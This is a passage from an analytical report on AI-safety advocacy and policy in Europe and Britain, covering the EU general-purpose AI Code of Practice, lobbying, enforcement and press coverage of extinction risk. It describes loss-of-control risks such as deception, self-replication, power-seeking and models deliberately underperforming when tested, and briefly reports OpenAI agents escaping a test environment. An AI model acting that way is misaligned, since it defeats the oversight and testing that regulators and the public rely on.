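Two safety organisations, The Future Society and Pour Demain, protested against this outcome even though their main concern was already on the compulsory list. They signed the letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) alongside Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups that work on rights. FLI is not among the signatories.

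The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* describes the final code as an attempt to "split the difference". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory must also draw up its own list of possible systemic risks. It must consider discrimination, privacy, democracy and images of child abuse for that list, but can decide that none of these is specific to high-impact capabilities.

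The risk the advocates feared most therefore stayed in every draft. The Act had made this easier, because its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, already mentioned "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". But the recitals also mention discrimination, so the Act's wording can't fully explain why loss of control became a compulsory risk and discrimination didn't. The drafters' own judgement and the companies' lobbying both favoured this outcome.

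### What signatories promise to do

The chapter defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and "power-seeking behaviour" among the possible causes. Much of this vocabulary comes from AI safety research, as does the word "corrigibility" in the Parliament's 2023 text.

Before selling a new model, a company must set out which levels of risk it will accept, defined in terms of the model's capabilities. It then works out how humans might lose control of the model, tests the model's abilities, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must allow for the possibility that the model notices it is being tested and deliberately does badly. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It reports the results to the AI Office.

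Independent evaluators also have to run tests. The chapter counts evaluators as independent only if they don't depend on the company for money, operations or management, and it suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. A company can skip outside testing if the new model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. A public call lasting 20 working days counts as a sufficient search. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, companies could often skip outside testing on the grounds that they found none.

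FLI had asked for an outside assessor since 2022 and failed to get one in the trilogue, so this was a gain. But FLI had wanted the assessor to check that a model met the rules before anyone could sell it. Under the code, outsiders test the model, and the company then uses criteria it wrote to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), by Henry Papadatos of SaferAI for AI Frontiers, contrasts this with aviation, where the American regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Papadatos, who had given feedback on the drafts, still called the code "a massive step in the right direction". He wrote that no company's existing safety policy covered all four risks properly, and that Meta's left out loss of control.

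He also identified an important gap for anyone who fears losing control of AI. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so the code doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. The company could use its most capable system to build the next one, and the AI Office would have no right to see it.

### Who was in the room

The European Commission held separate workshops with the companies, officially because the code was mainly addressed to them (*First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024). Other organisations had fewer chances to speak. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that about 350 of them had to submit questions in advance through an app, where participants voted on them. They couldn't unmute themselves and could respond to speakers only with emojis. The AI Office had promised minutes of the company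 workshops but didn't distribute them. It held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials said only minor changes were possible.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. They did, but 1,000 people on mute could do little to offset the developers' private meetings with the authors. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain was less concerned than most campaigners. He described the arrangement as a compromise, since the Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

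The companies' access seems to have grown towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), a former Commission director and a researcher at The Future Society, wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* in June 2025 that the Commission had shown the latest text only to a few leading American companies. They thought officials had started to measure the code's success by how many big companies signed it. This gave the companies bargaining power, because each could threaten not to sign. Meta had announced in February, months before the text was final, that it wouldn't sign.

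The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the groups were taking a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft "partner of the year" award while working on the code. The consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, so they had some influence over what the drafters read, but the campaigners did not show that this influence had changed any wording. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties weren't automatically a conflict of interest.

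It is odd that outside testing survived if the companies had such good access. One reason may be that they cared more about copyright. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had pushed back on external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft replaced a duty to check other people's datasets with a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Outside testing was also easier to concede. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time*, FLI's Risto Uuk pointed out that many of the companies already let Britain's institute and others test their models.

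Academics and campaigners also pressed for testing until the end. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Stuart Russell and more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to Ursula von der Leyen on 25 June 2025. They asked for compulsory third-party testing and 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. The March draft already included external assessments, so the letter may have helped to keep the clause but can't have introduced it.

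### Nearly everyone but Meta

On 1 August 2025 the Commission confirmed the code as an official way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the first to sign, and Meta declined, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). A year later, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, start-ups whose governments had tried to block binding rules in 2023, had also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, which fits the view that companies found the copyright chapter harder to accept. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, weren't on the list.

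Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act still requires Meta, which didn't sign, to assess systemic risks and persuade the AI Office that its own method is good enough. For signatories, following the code is the easiest way to show that they comply with the Act. This gives the code more force than the promises companies made at Bletchley, which had no law behind them.

### The turn to competitiveness

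While the experts were drafting, European politics moved away from regulation. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report in 2024 that blamed much of Europe's economic weakness on inconsistent and restrictive rules. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) cites the report's finding that only 11 per cent of EU firms used AI, against a target of 75 per cent by 2030.

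The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, the third in the series that Rishi Sunak had started at Bletchley, showed how the political mood had changed. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could "kill" the technology. Von der Leyen, who had read out a warning of extinction in 2023, now said she wanted Europe to be "one of the leading AI continents". Virkkunen promised that the code would create no extra burden. "There was barely any discussion of safety," Uuk told PYMNTS. Around the same time, the Commission dropped a planned law that would have helped consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI.

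The Trump administration also threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. In April, its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to criticise the code, Euronews (2025) reported. The mission also wanted the EU to pause the Act.

On 3 July 2025, 46 chief executives of European companies joined in with an open letter asking for a two-year pause on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A week later, Caroli and Uuk (2025) replied in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* that there was no reason to delay the general-purpose rules. In a separate letter, 43 associations, including EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, asked the Commission not to delay or reopen any of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. The Commission refused a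 general delay at that stage, and the general-purpose duties took effect on 2 August.

### What the Digital Omnibus left alone

The refusal didn't hold for the rest of the Act. Later in 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The part on AI came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Makers of machinery, medical devices and other regulated products that contain AI have until 2 August 2028, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

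It didn't postpone the duties on makers of general-purpose models. Six days after it came into force, the Commission gained its powers to enforce those duties, on the date the Act originally set. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them.

In 2021, the Commission proposed to put all the duties on the Lyon firm with the hiring tool. Now the firm's American supplier has duties that the Commission can enforce, while the firm's own high-risk duties won't start until the end of 2027.

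There were practical reasons to treat the two sets of rules differently. The general-purpose duties were "already applicable", as a Council of the EU document on the change notes, and most of the leading companies had promised to follow the code. A pause would have removed rules they were already following. The high-risk duties had not begun, and the technical standards meant to explain them were late. A business campaign, European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, asked for a delay to the high-risk rules on those grounds. The alliance had wanted strict duties for model makers since 2022, and a small firm could sensibly want those duties enforced while the high-risk rules were delayed.

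The two sets of rules also impose costs on different groups. High-risk duties fall on thousands of European manufacturers, employers and software firms, whose governments can argue on their behalf. The chairs of the code's safety chapter expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, most of them American.

Campaigning explains less. Digital-rights groups fought for the high-risk rules with a far larger coalition than FLI had, and lost. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blamed lobbying by large technology companies for the whole package. If that lobbying was responsible, it is strange that the companies failed to delay the rules that applied to them most directly. The advocates' best claim to credit is indirect, because if Bengio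 and the other experts had not finished the code, companies could have said that nobody knew how to comply with the general-purpose duties either.

### Paris and Berlin

France led the resistance to binding rules in 2023, largely on Mistral's behalf. It has had less reason to resist since, because Mistral can accept the rules that resulted. Nemitz and Oueslati noted that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in early 2025 that regulation wasn't Europe's main problem, and instead blamed its fragmented market and companies' slowness to adopt AI.

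In September 2025, the French advocacy group CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley launched an international call for "red lines", limits that no AI system or developer should be allowed to cross. They asked governments to agree on these limits by the end of 2026. Many prominent scientists signed, including Hinton and Bengio, but no such agreement existed at the start of December 2026. CeSIA may have achieved more with its comments on the code, if its director is right that some of them went into the final draft word for word.

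The dispute in Germany was about AI in industry, not superintelligence. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI and wanted machinery and medical devices to follow their own sectors' laws instead of the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, the disagreement helped to break up a trilogue on the Omnibus in spring 2026. The day before the meeting, Merz's coalition partners, the Social Democrats, had sent their MEPs a letter headed "VERY URGENT!", urging them to resist him. They argued that his changes would leave gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones.

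ControlAI has tried to repeat its British campaign in Germany with little success. In April 2026, the German version of its statement had one named supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. ControlAI hadn't adapted the page very carefully, so it called for protecting Germans from superintelligence but said that "Canada should negotiate" a ban, and it invited members of the House of Lords to get in touch. Having one supporter in the 630-member Bundestag, compared with 93 in Westminster, suggests that the British results owed a lot to ControlAI's London staff.

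### Loss of control returns to Parliament

By early 2026 some MEPs were willing to talk about losing control of AI, which few had done in 2023. At the February meeting with PauseAI in Brussels, Stuart Russell told them, "We are on a trajectory towards a loss of control." He said that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 10 to 50 per cent. Surveys suggest a lower figure. In the largest, from 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent.

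PauseAI reports that Benifei called loss of control a real threat and said, "We need to deal with the risk." Only the second remark is a direct quotation, and PauseAI had a strong incentive to report the remarks most favorable to its cause. Three years earlier Benifei had dismissed "apocalyptic scenarios", though he had also said that existential risks existed, so this was a change of emphasis. Another MEP, Ondřej Kolář, wanted to regulate "the pace of development".

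Maxime Fournes of PauseAI also answered the objection that Europe doesn't build frontier AI. He argued that the EU could, in principle, slow down American and Chinese laboratories by restricting sales of chipmaking equipment. The factories that make the chips used to train frontier AI depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, which uses optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany. No MEP in PauseAI's account took up the idea, and any government that tried it would provoke a conflict with the US government.

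In April Anthropic gave legislators a more concrete reason to worry when it announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company decided not to release it. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic, Virkkunen and the head of the AI Office to a hearing, and the company briefed the Commission on the model's abilities. Farrell argued in Tech Policy Press that Mythos was a good test of the two European approaches. Britain's AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model within six days, but only because Anthropic cooperated. The AI Office had a legal basis to demand information if Anthropic planned to sell the model in the EU.

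### Making the rules enforceable

FLI spent that spring on enforcement procedure. In March the Commission had published draft rules on how it would test models and punish companies. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed much of the draft. It would let the Commission inspect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), make a company switch off any logging that would show what the inspectors were testing, and take urgent measures before finishing an investigation.

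Uuk asked for seven improvements, among them:

- access to versions of a model without its safeguards, to see what it can do at its worst;
- power to take urgent measures against models already on sale, and at any stage of an investigation;
- confidentiality for firms that complain about a company whose model they depend on;
- published summaries of what the Commission finds;
- a ban on evaluators having ties to AI companies during their appointment or for a year afterwards, with limits on past ties from August 2028.

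Delaying the limits on past ties was a sensible concession, because most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them. Applying the limits from the start would have left the Commission with few people to hire. The document shows that FLI is good at working on details that newspapers mostly wouldn't report but that could matter in an inspection. For example, access to a model without its safeguards could determine whether an inspector finds anything. The Commission's draft already contained the strongest powers, so FLI could claim influence only over what changed afterwards.

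Bengio, Russell and several MEPs also signed an open letter asking the Commission to use its powers fully, according to CERNAI, a research centre whose director signed it too. But the AI Office plans to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use formal powers where necessary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. At the end of July 2026, the Commission had a new team of 38 people to respond to AI risks (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The chairs of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. They had also warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, far too many for a small team to examine closely, and asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

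### Whose idea was it to slow down?

In her annual speech to the Parliament on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen said she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) quotes her. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

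Von der Leyen took both the phrase and the argument from the companies, though an advocate who remembered the Paris summit might have felt vindicated. Four days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay urging laboratories to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside the laboratories. He also wanted an exemption from American competition law so that the companies could coordinate. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, saying that competition already gave companies a reason to build safely.

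Von der Leyen was open about where she got the idea, telling MEPs that the chief executives of the most advanced companies had said it was time to slow down, and that if the people developing the technology thought so, "then we should be too". In 2023 she had mentioned academics and experts as well as developers. After she said in May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning the following year, more than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the remark and accused her of repeating companies' "AI hype", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Her forecast looks better after Mythos than it did then, but the scientists' complaint about her sources still applied in September.

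The advocates may have had an indirect effect, since FLI asked for a slowdown in 2023 and Amodei signed that year's statement on extinction. But FLI wanted governments to impose a pause if companies refused one, whereas von der Leyen offered to help companies with a slowdown they would design themselves. She made the offer six weeks after the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine those companies.

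MEPs had mixed reactions. Sceptics pointed out that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). This is a fair objection to any European attempt to control the pace of research, but a weaker one to rules on selling models in Europe, which American companies have mostly agreed to follow.

Von der Leyen gave no date for the talks and named no companies, and by early December 2026 there seemed to be no public report that they had taken place. The leaders of the EU's member states did hold their first summit on AI, in Dublin on 13 November. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they heard from Hinton, who has spent years warning about extinction, and from Mensch, whose company had fought the rules for foundation models. By then, the EU's plan for very large AI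 data centres had stalled. On her way into the summit, von der Leyen talked about using data from European factories to catch up in the AI race, according to *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (B.T., 2026).

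## How do advocates reach the press, and what does European coverage show?

Advocates get into European news mainly by offering reporters material they would want anyway, such as famous names, a new poll or a letter no other newspaper has seen. Extinction is still a minor theme in the coverage. In one large study, 9 per cent of European articles about AI's harms mentioned it, while more than half covered effects on jobs, politics and the rest of society. Coverage of extinction increased sharply in September 2026, partly because an Anthropic researcher resigned, which no campaign group appears to have planned.

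### Names, exclusives and polls

An open letter about AI makes the news if the right people sign it, and there are few such people. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study of British and American news over 30 years, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space. A campaign that can get Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to sign has the support of people reporters would already call for comment.

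The letter that asked Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence in September 2026 relied on well-known people who are not authorities on AI. Stan picked out the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, Northern Ireland's former first minister Arlene Foster and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin. They rarely agree, which made the list newsworthy. The actor Stephen Fry, who compares the danger of AI to that of nuclear power, has also endorsed ControlAI.

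ControlAI seems to have given that letter to the Guardian first. The letter is dated 11 September, and the Guardian's Robert Booth reported it the same day with a comment from Alex Sobel, the bill's sponsor, so Booth had probably seen it in advance. TNW followed four days later and credited the Guardian. The Guardian had also reported in December 2025 that scores of parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's call for regulation, and ControlAI's home page still displays that story. Companies and ministries also offer stories to one newspaper first. The newspaper gets a story its rivals don't have, and the campaign usually gets more space than it would from a press release.

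A small number of reporters write much of the news about AI, so an advocacy group that earns the trust of a few of them can reach a large audience. Ryazanov and colleagues mention a study of four British and American outlets in which one journalist had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles. Specialist reporters also know the subject well enough to spot a weak claim, so earning their trust doesn't mean they will repeat whatever the group tells them.

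Advocates can get press coverage by commissioning polls, which give newspapers a number for a headline. In January 2025 YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, and TIME reported the results. Of those questioned, 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release, and 60 per cent wanted to outlaw "smarter-than-human" AI. ControlAI chose the subject, as it had for its poll during the AI Act negotiations, and respondents could endorse safety without giving anything up. Support might have been lower if the questions had mentioned slower medical research or lost investment.

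Opinion pieces let campaigners make their case in their own words. Sobel wrote for LabourList, which Labour members read, and later for PoliticsHome, which covers Westminster. In the PoliticsHome piece, he argued that his bill would force the government to "reckon with the threats on our doorstep". Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, made the case to TIME's international readers in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), two weeks after Sobel introduced the bill. Such articles show that an editor thought the argument worth printing, but they are weak evidence of what the outlet's own reporters think is important.

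Protests mostly provide the press with pictures. In June 2025 a small crowd from PauseAI staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety information it had promised. Two months later 60 British lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint, and TIME reported the letter as an exclusive. The protest may have helped to get the issue noticed, but the lawmakers' signatures made it a political story.

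Campaigners also make technical proposals easy to report. ControlAI describes the emergency powers in the data-centre amendment as a "kill switch", and the Telegraph covered the amendment.

None of this shows how much coverage the advocates caused. ControlAI's home page has a "Featured in" strip, but one of its links goes to an NBC News story about watermarks and deepfakes, a separate issue from extinction. The most detailed outside assessment of the group, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, deliberately excludes its media work.

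### Paying creators and journalists

Some advocates reach audiences through online creators instead of relying on the press. ControlAI has sponsored videos on established YouTube channels, including an episode of the American science show SciShow called *We've Lost Control of AI*. CeSIA coaches YouTubers, and FLI runs a programme that funds online creators.

Viewers can take a sponsorship into account when the host names the sponsor. But they often trust a presenter they have watched for years more than they would trust a campaign group, and the sponsor is paying for that trust. View counts are also a weak measure of influence, because they don't show whether anyone watched to the end or changed their mind.

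Grants to journalists raise a harder problem, since readers expect news to be independent. The best-known example is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit whose donors have included Open Philanthropy and FLI. It trains reporters and helps fund their placements in newsrooms, including TIME's. Its main safeguard is that the host newsroom assigns and edits the stories, and donors have no say in them.

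That protects individual articles well enough, but it has less influence on which subjects a newsroom covers. A newsroom that accepts a subsidised AI reporter will publish more about AI, a subject the donors care about. Fellows who come through a network concerned with catastrophic risk may also find such risk more newsworthy than their colleagues do, without anyone telling them to.

The unsubsidised press wasn't neutral, though. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study of British coverage by the Reuters Institute in Oxford, found that nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI were prompted by industry products, initiatives or announcements. A reporter with time to investigate AI companies could correct some of that, but few newsrooms can afford one. The objection could be tested by comparing what fellows write with what other AI reporters at the same outlets write. It would be much stronger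 if the fellows covered extinction far more often.

### A small share of the news

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the best figures on how often extinction appears in AI coverage. The researchers found English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 and were able to download 42,853 of them. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify and summarise the harms each article described. It detected harms in 16,312 articles from 27 countries and sorted them into categories the researchers had developed by hand on a sample.

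| Type of risk | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and election manipulation | 52.2% | 50.9% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 34.3% | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 16.0% | 14.1% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 9.0% | 6.7% |

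The percentages are shares of articles that report harm, not of all articles about AI, and they add up to more than 100 because one article can mention several risks. Worldwide, about 1,180 of the harm articles mentioned existential risk, which is 7.2 per cent of them and under 3 per cent of everything the researchers downloaded.

Even these figures are probably a little high. When the researchers checked GPT-4o against human coders, it caught 95 per cent of the existential risks but was right only 75 per cent of the time when it used that label. A rough correction for Europe is:

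9.0% × 0.75 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 7.1%

This assumes that the model made the same mistakes in Europe as elsewhere, and it rests on only 38 human-coded examples. The published instructions to the model also wrongly define "existential_threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in the definition from the line above. The model matched the coders so well that it must have relied on the category's name instead of this definition.

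The European articles are mostly British. Of the 7,081 that the researchers downloaded, 4,846 came from Britain, 1,320 from Ireland, 253 from Germany, 217 from France and 26 from Italy, all in English. The figures therefore can't show whether readers of Le Monde or the Frankfurter Allgemeine see more or less about extinction than Guardian readers do.

The researchers also couldn't download most articles behind paywalls. The study covers a good deal of what the public can read for free, but it may miss much of what ministers and their advisers read, which matters for judging political influence. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI", for example, appeared behind the Financial Times's paywall.

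Across all regions, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing outlets, in 9.1 per cent of their articles on AI harms against 6.8 per cent. In Europe, left-wing outlets particularly emphasised legal and rights-related risks, which featured in 52.1 per cent of their articles. That matches the priorities of digital-rights groups, but left-wing outlets made up only 2.5 per cent of the European sample.

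*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, examines national differences more closely. It covers 12,385 articles from six countries, of which Britain is the only European one. Malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, was the most common subject in Britain at 38.0 per cent, compared with 31.1 per cent in the United States. Inequality, jobs and the environment came second in Britain at 36.8 per cent.

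The follow-up doesn't show whether extinction had become more prominent, because it puts weak chatbot guardrails and AI causing human extinction in the same category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". In America, left-wing outlets tended to write about the first problem and right-wing outlets about the second. The researchers didn't attempt the same comparison for Britain.

Older studies give a patchy picture of other countries. A Dutch study from 2020 found that business newspapers generally covered AI more favourably than national newspapers did. The title of a 2022 German study, *Everything, but Hardly Any Science Fiction*, suggests that the German press didn't often write about killer robots. In Britain, a study of headlines about AI and ChatGPT in early 2023 found no strong divide between left and right. An earlier British study had found one, with right-leaning papers emphasising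 economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning papers discrimination and privacy. These studies all cover the period before the open letters or shortly after them.

### What ChatGPT did to the news

Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the six months after. They took 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, five of them British, including the BBC, the Guardian and the Daily Mail. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, just over sixfold. (The paper's abstract says tenfold, which doesn't match its own results.)

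The share of articles with at least one sentence linking AI to danger, crime, deception or similar subjects also rose, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Warning language became about three times as common. Two people read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent.

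The increase is less encouraging for people trying to raise the alarm than it sounds, because most of it comes from growth in the total number of articles. The averages imply about 300 articles with danger language before ChatGPT and 2,260 afterwards. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been about 1,900, so the change in tone accounts for less than a fifth of the increase.

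Extinction was only part of the change in tone. Much of the new worry was about practical matters such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague threats also made up a larger share of the sentences about danger, rising from 13 to 28 per cent in one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent in the other's. Some of these sentences were probably about extinction, but the category also includes any unexplained reference to "the risks of AI".

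The researchers don't claim that ChatGPT caused the change, and their second period also includes the release of GPT-4, FLI's pause letter and, one day before the data end, the statement on extinction. The articles are dated, so researchers could split the period at 29 March, when the press began covering the pause letter, and check whether warnings jumped. A jump would be some evidence that the letter had an effect, although GPT-4 had come out only two weeks earlier. Most of the second period fell before the pause letter, so the letter can't explain the whole rise in coverage.

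### How a few articles can matter

Nine per cent of coverage can be enough to influence a government, because politicians react to particular stories, often ones about people they know, rather than to the overall mix of news. Twelve MEPs answered the pause letter less than three weeks after it made the news, when most articles about AI had nothing to do with extinction.

Stories about extinction also tend to come in bursts. A subject covered in a few articles a month for most of the year, then in dozens in one week, will have a low annual share of coverage but may dominate the news in the week when a minister has to answer questions. Job losses are in the news all the time, and there is no particular day when anyone has to respond to them.

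In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers*, ControlAI says it wants to create "common knowledge", meaning that politicians know about the danger and know that their colleagues know too. An MP who privately worries about superintelligence may fear looking foolish, but speaking up is less risky once a newspaper reports that scores of colleagues have signed a statement on it. On this view, the most important readers of the Guardian's December 2025 story were the MPs who hadn't signed yet.

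The theory is plausible, and it fits Max Tegmark's 2023 remark about people who feared looking like "paranoid Luddites". ControlAI could easily test it, because it knows when each politician signed. Those dates would be far more informative than a strip of newspaper logos, because they would show whether signatures came in faster in the weeks after press coverage than before.

Even if the theory is right, coverage mainly helps get an issue discussed. Societal risks get more than five times as much European coverage as existential risks, but that hasn't guaranteed laws on job losses.

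### What readers take away

The Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch group that wants to change public debate, has tested whether news items raise awareness of AI risk. In 2023 it asked Americans and Dutch people which events might cause human extinction in the next century, showed them an article or video about AI, and asked again. More people named AI the second time.

This result is unsurprising, because the participants had just read or watched something about AI killing everyone, and being asked the same question twice hints at the expected answer. The experiment shows that people understood the message, but not that they would remember it a month later or that it would affect how they vote.

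The observatory's repeated surveys are more useful because they record what people say before being shown anything. The share of Americans who named AI rose from about 7 per cent in late 2022 to about 12 per cent in spring 2023, so most people still didn't think of it without prompting. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter all came in between, and any of them could have caused the rise.

In Britain, 60 per cent of respondents to ControlAI's poll supported outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI, while in America 12 per cent thought of AI unprompted when asked "Which events might cause human extinction?" These results are compatible, even apart from the difference in country, because the American question measures whether AI comes to mind and ControlAI's measures what people say once a pollster has raised the subject. Many people probably have no settled opinion on superintelligence but lean towards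 caution when asked.

Academic research doesn't fill the gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found almost nothing on artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. Only 3.2 per cent of the studies, about eight, analysed news media. Researchers have asked people a lot about trust in medical AI and self-driving cars, but very little about the danger that ControlAI and FLI are trying to publicise.

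### September 2026

Autumn 2026 offers a test of whether campaigns or events bring the press to the subject. Unfortunately, both arrived in the same week.

| Date | Planned by campaigners or politicians | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September | A conference in Parliament on superintelligence; ControlAI publishes its draft bill | |
| 8 September | Sobel introduces the bill; TIME covers the push for a ban | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
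| 11 September | Letter to Burnham, first reported in the Guardian | |
| 12 September | | Dario Amodei calls for slower development; Sam Altman and Elon Musk agree |
| 16 September | Ursula von der Leyen's annual speech | |
| 23 September | Miotti's article in TIME | |

Figueiredo (2026) reported on the conference for MLex, a subscription regulatory news service, in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*. Speakers asked for licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for the AI Security Institute. The article says that they had "once again rallied" for new rules, which suggests that the reporter saw the event as routine.

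The next day Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X, as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported. He accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that his posts reached 100 million people. X counts views, and one person can account for several, so the number of readers was probably smaller. It would still be far larger than the "hundreds of thousands of people" whom ControlAI says it helps to understand the risks.

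Coxon had several advantages over a campaigner. He had spent three years at Anthropic and, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, gave up his equity to leave, so nobody could easily accuse him of trying to make money from the warning. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, unexpectedly supported him, replying that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. A newspaper would find that exchange hard to ignore, whether or not a British backbencher had introduced a bill the same day.

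The company chiefs drew still more attention to the subject. When von der Leyen told the Parliament that it was time to slow down, she cited them and not Coxon, ControlAI or the bill. That is fairly strong evidence that she wanted people to think the chiefs had persuaded her, but weaker evidence that they had done so.

Events had been helping the campaign since July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment. On 30 July, Ahmed (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that politicians in London increasingly thought it should be, and named the Labour peer Luciana Berger as leading the effort through ControlAI. ControlAI had been making that argument for well over a year. Perrigo likewise linked the bills to ban superintelligence to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control.

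By November the government itself was supplying news about AI risk. On 30 November, shortly after the cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, Burnham released a letter from the AI Security Institute, which said that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who questioned Burnham that day, said the "urgent debate over the past month" was about companies using AI to improve AI, and didn't credit a campaign with starting it, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

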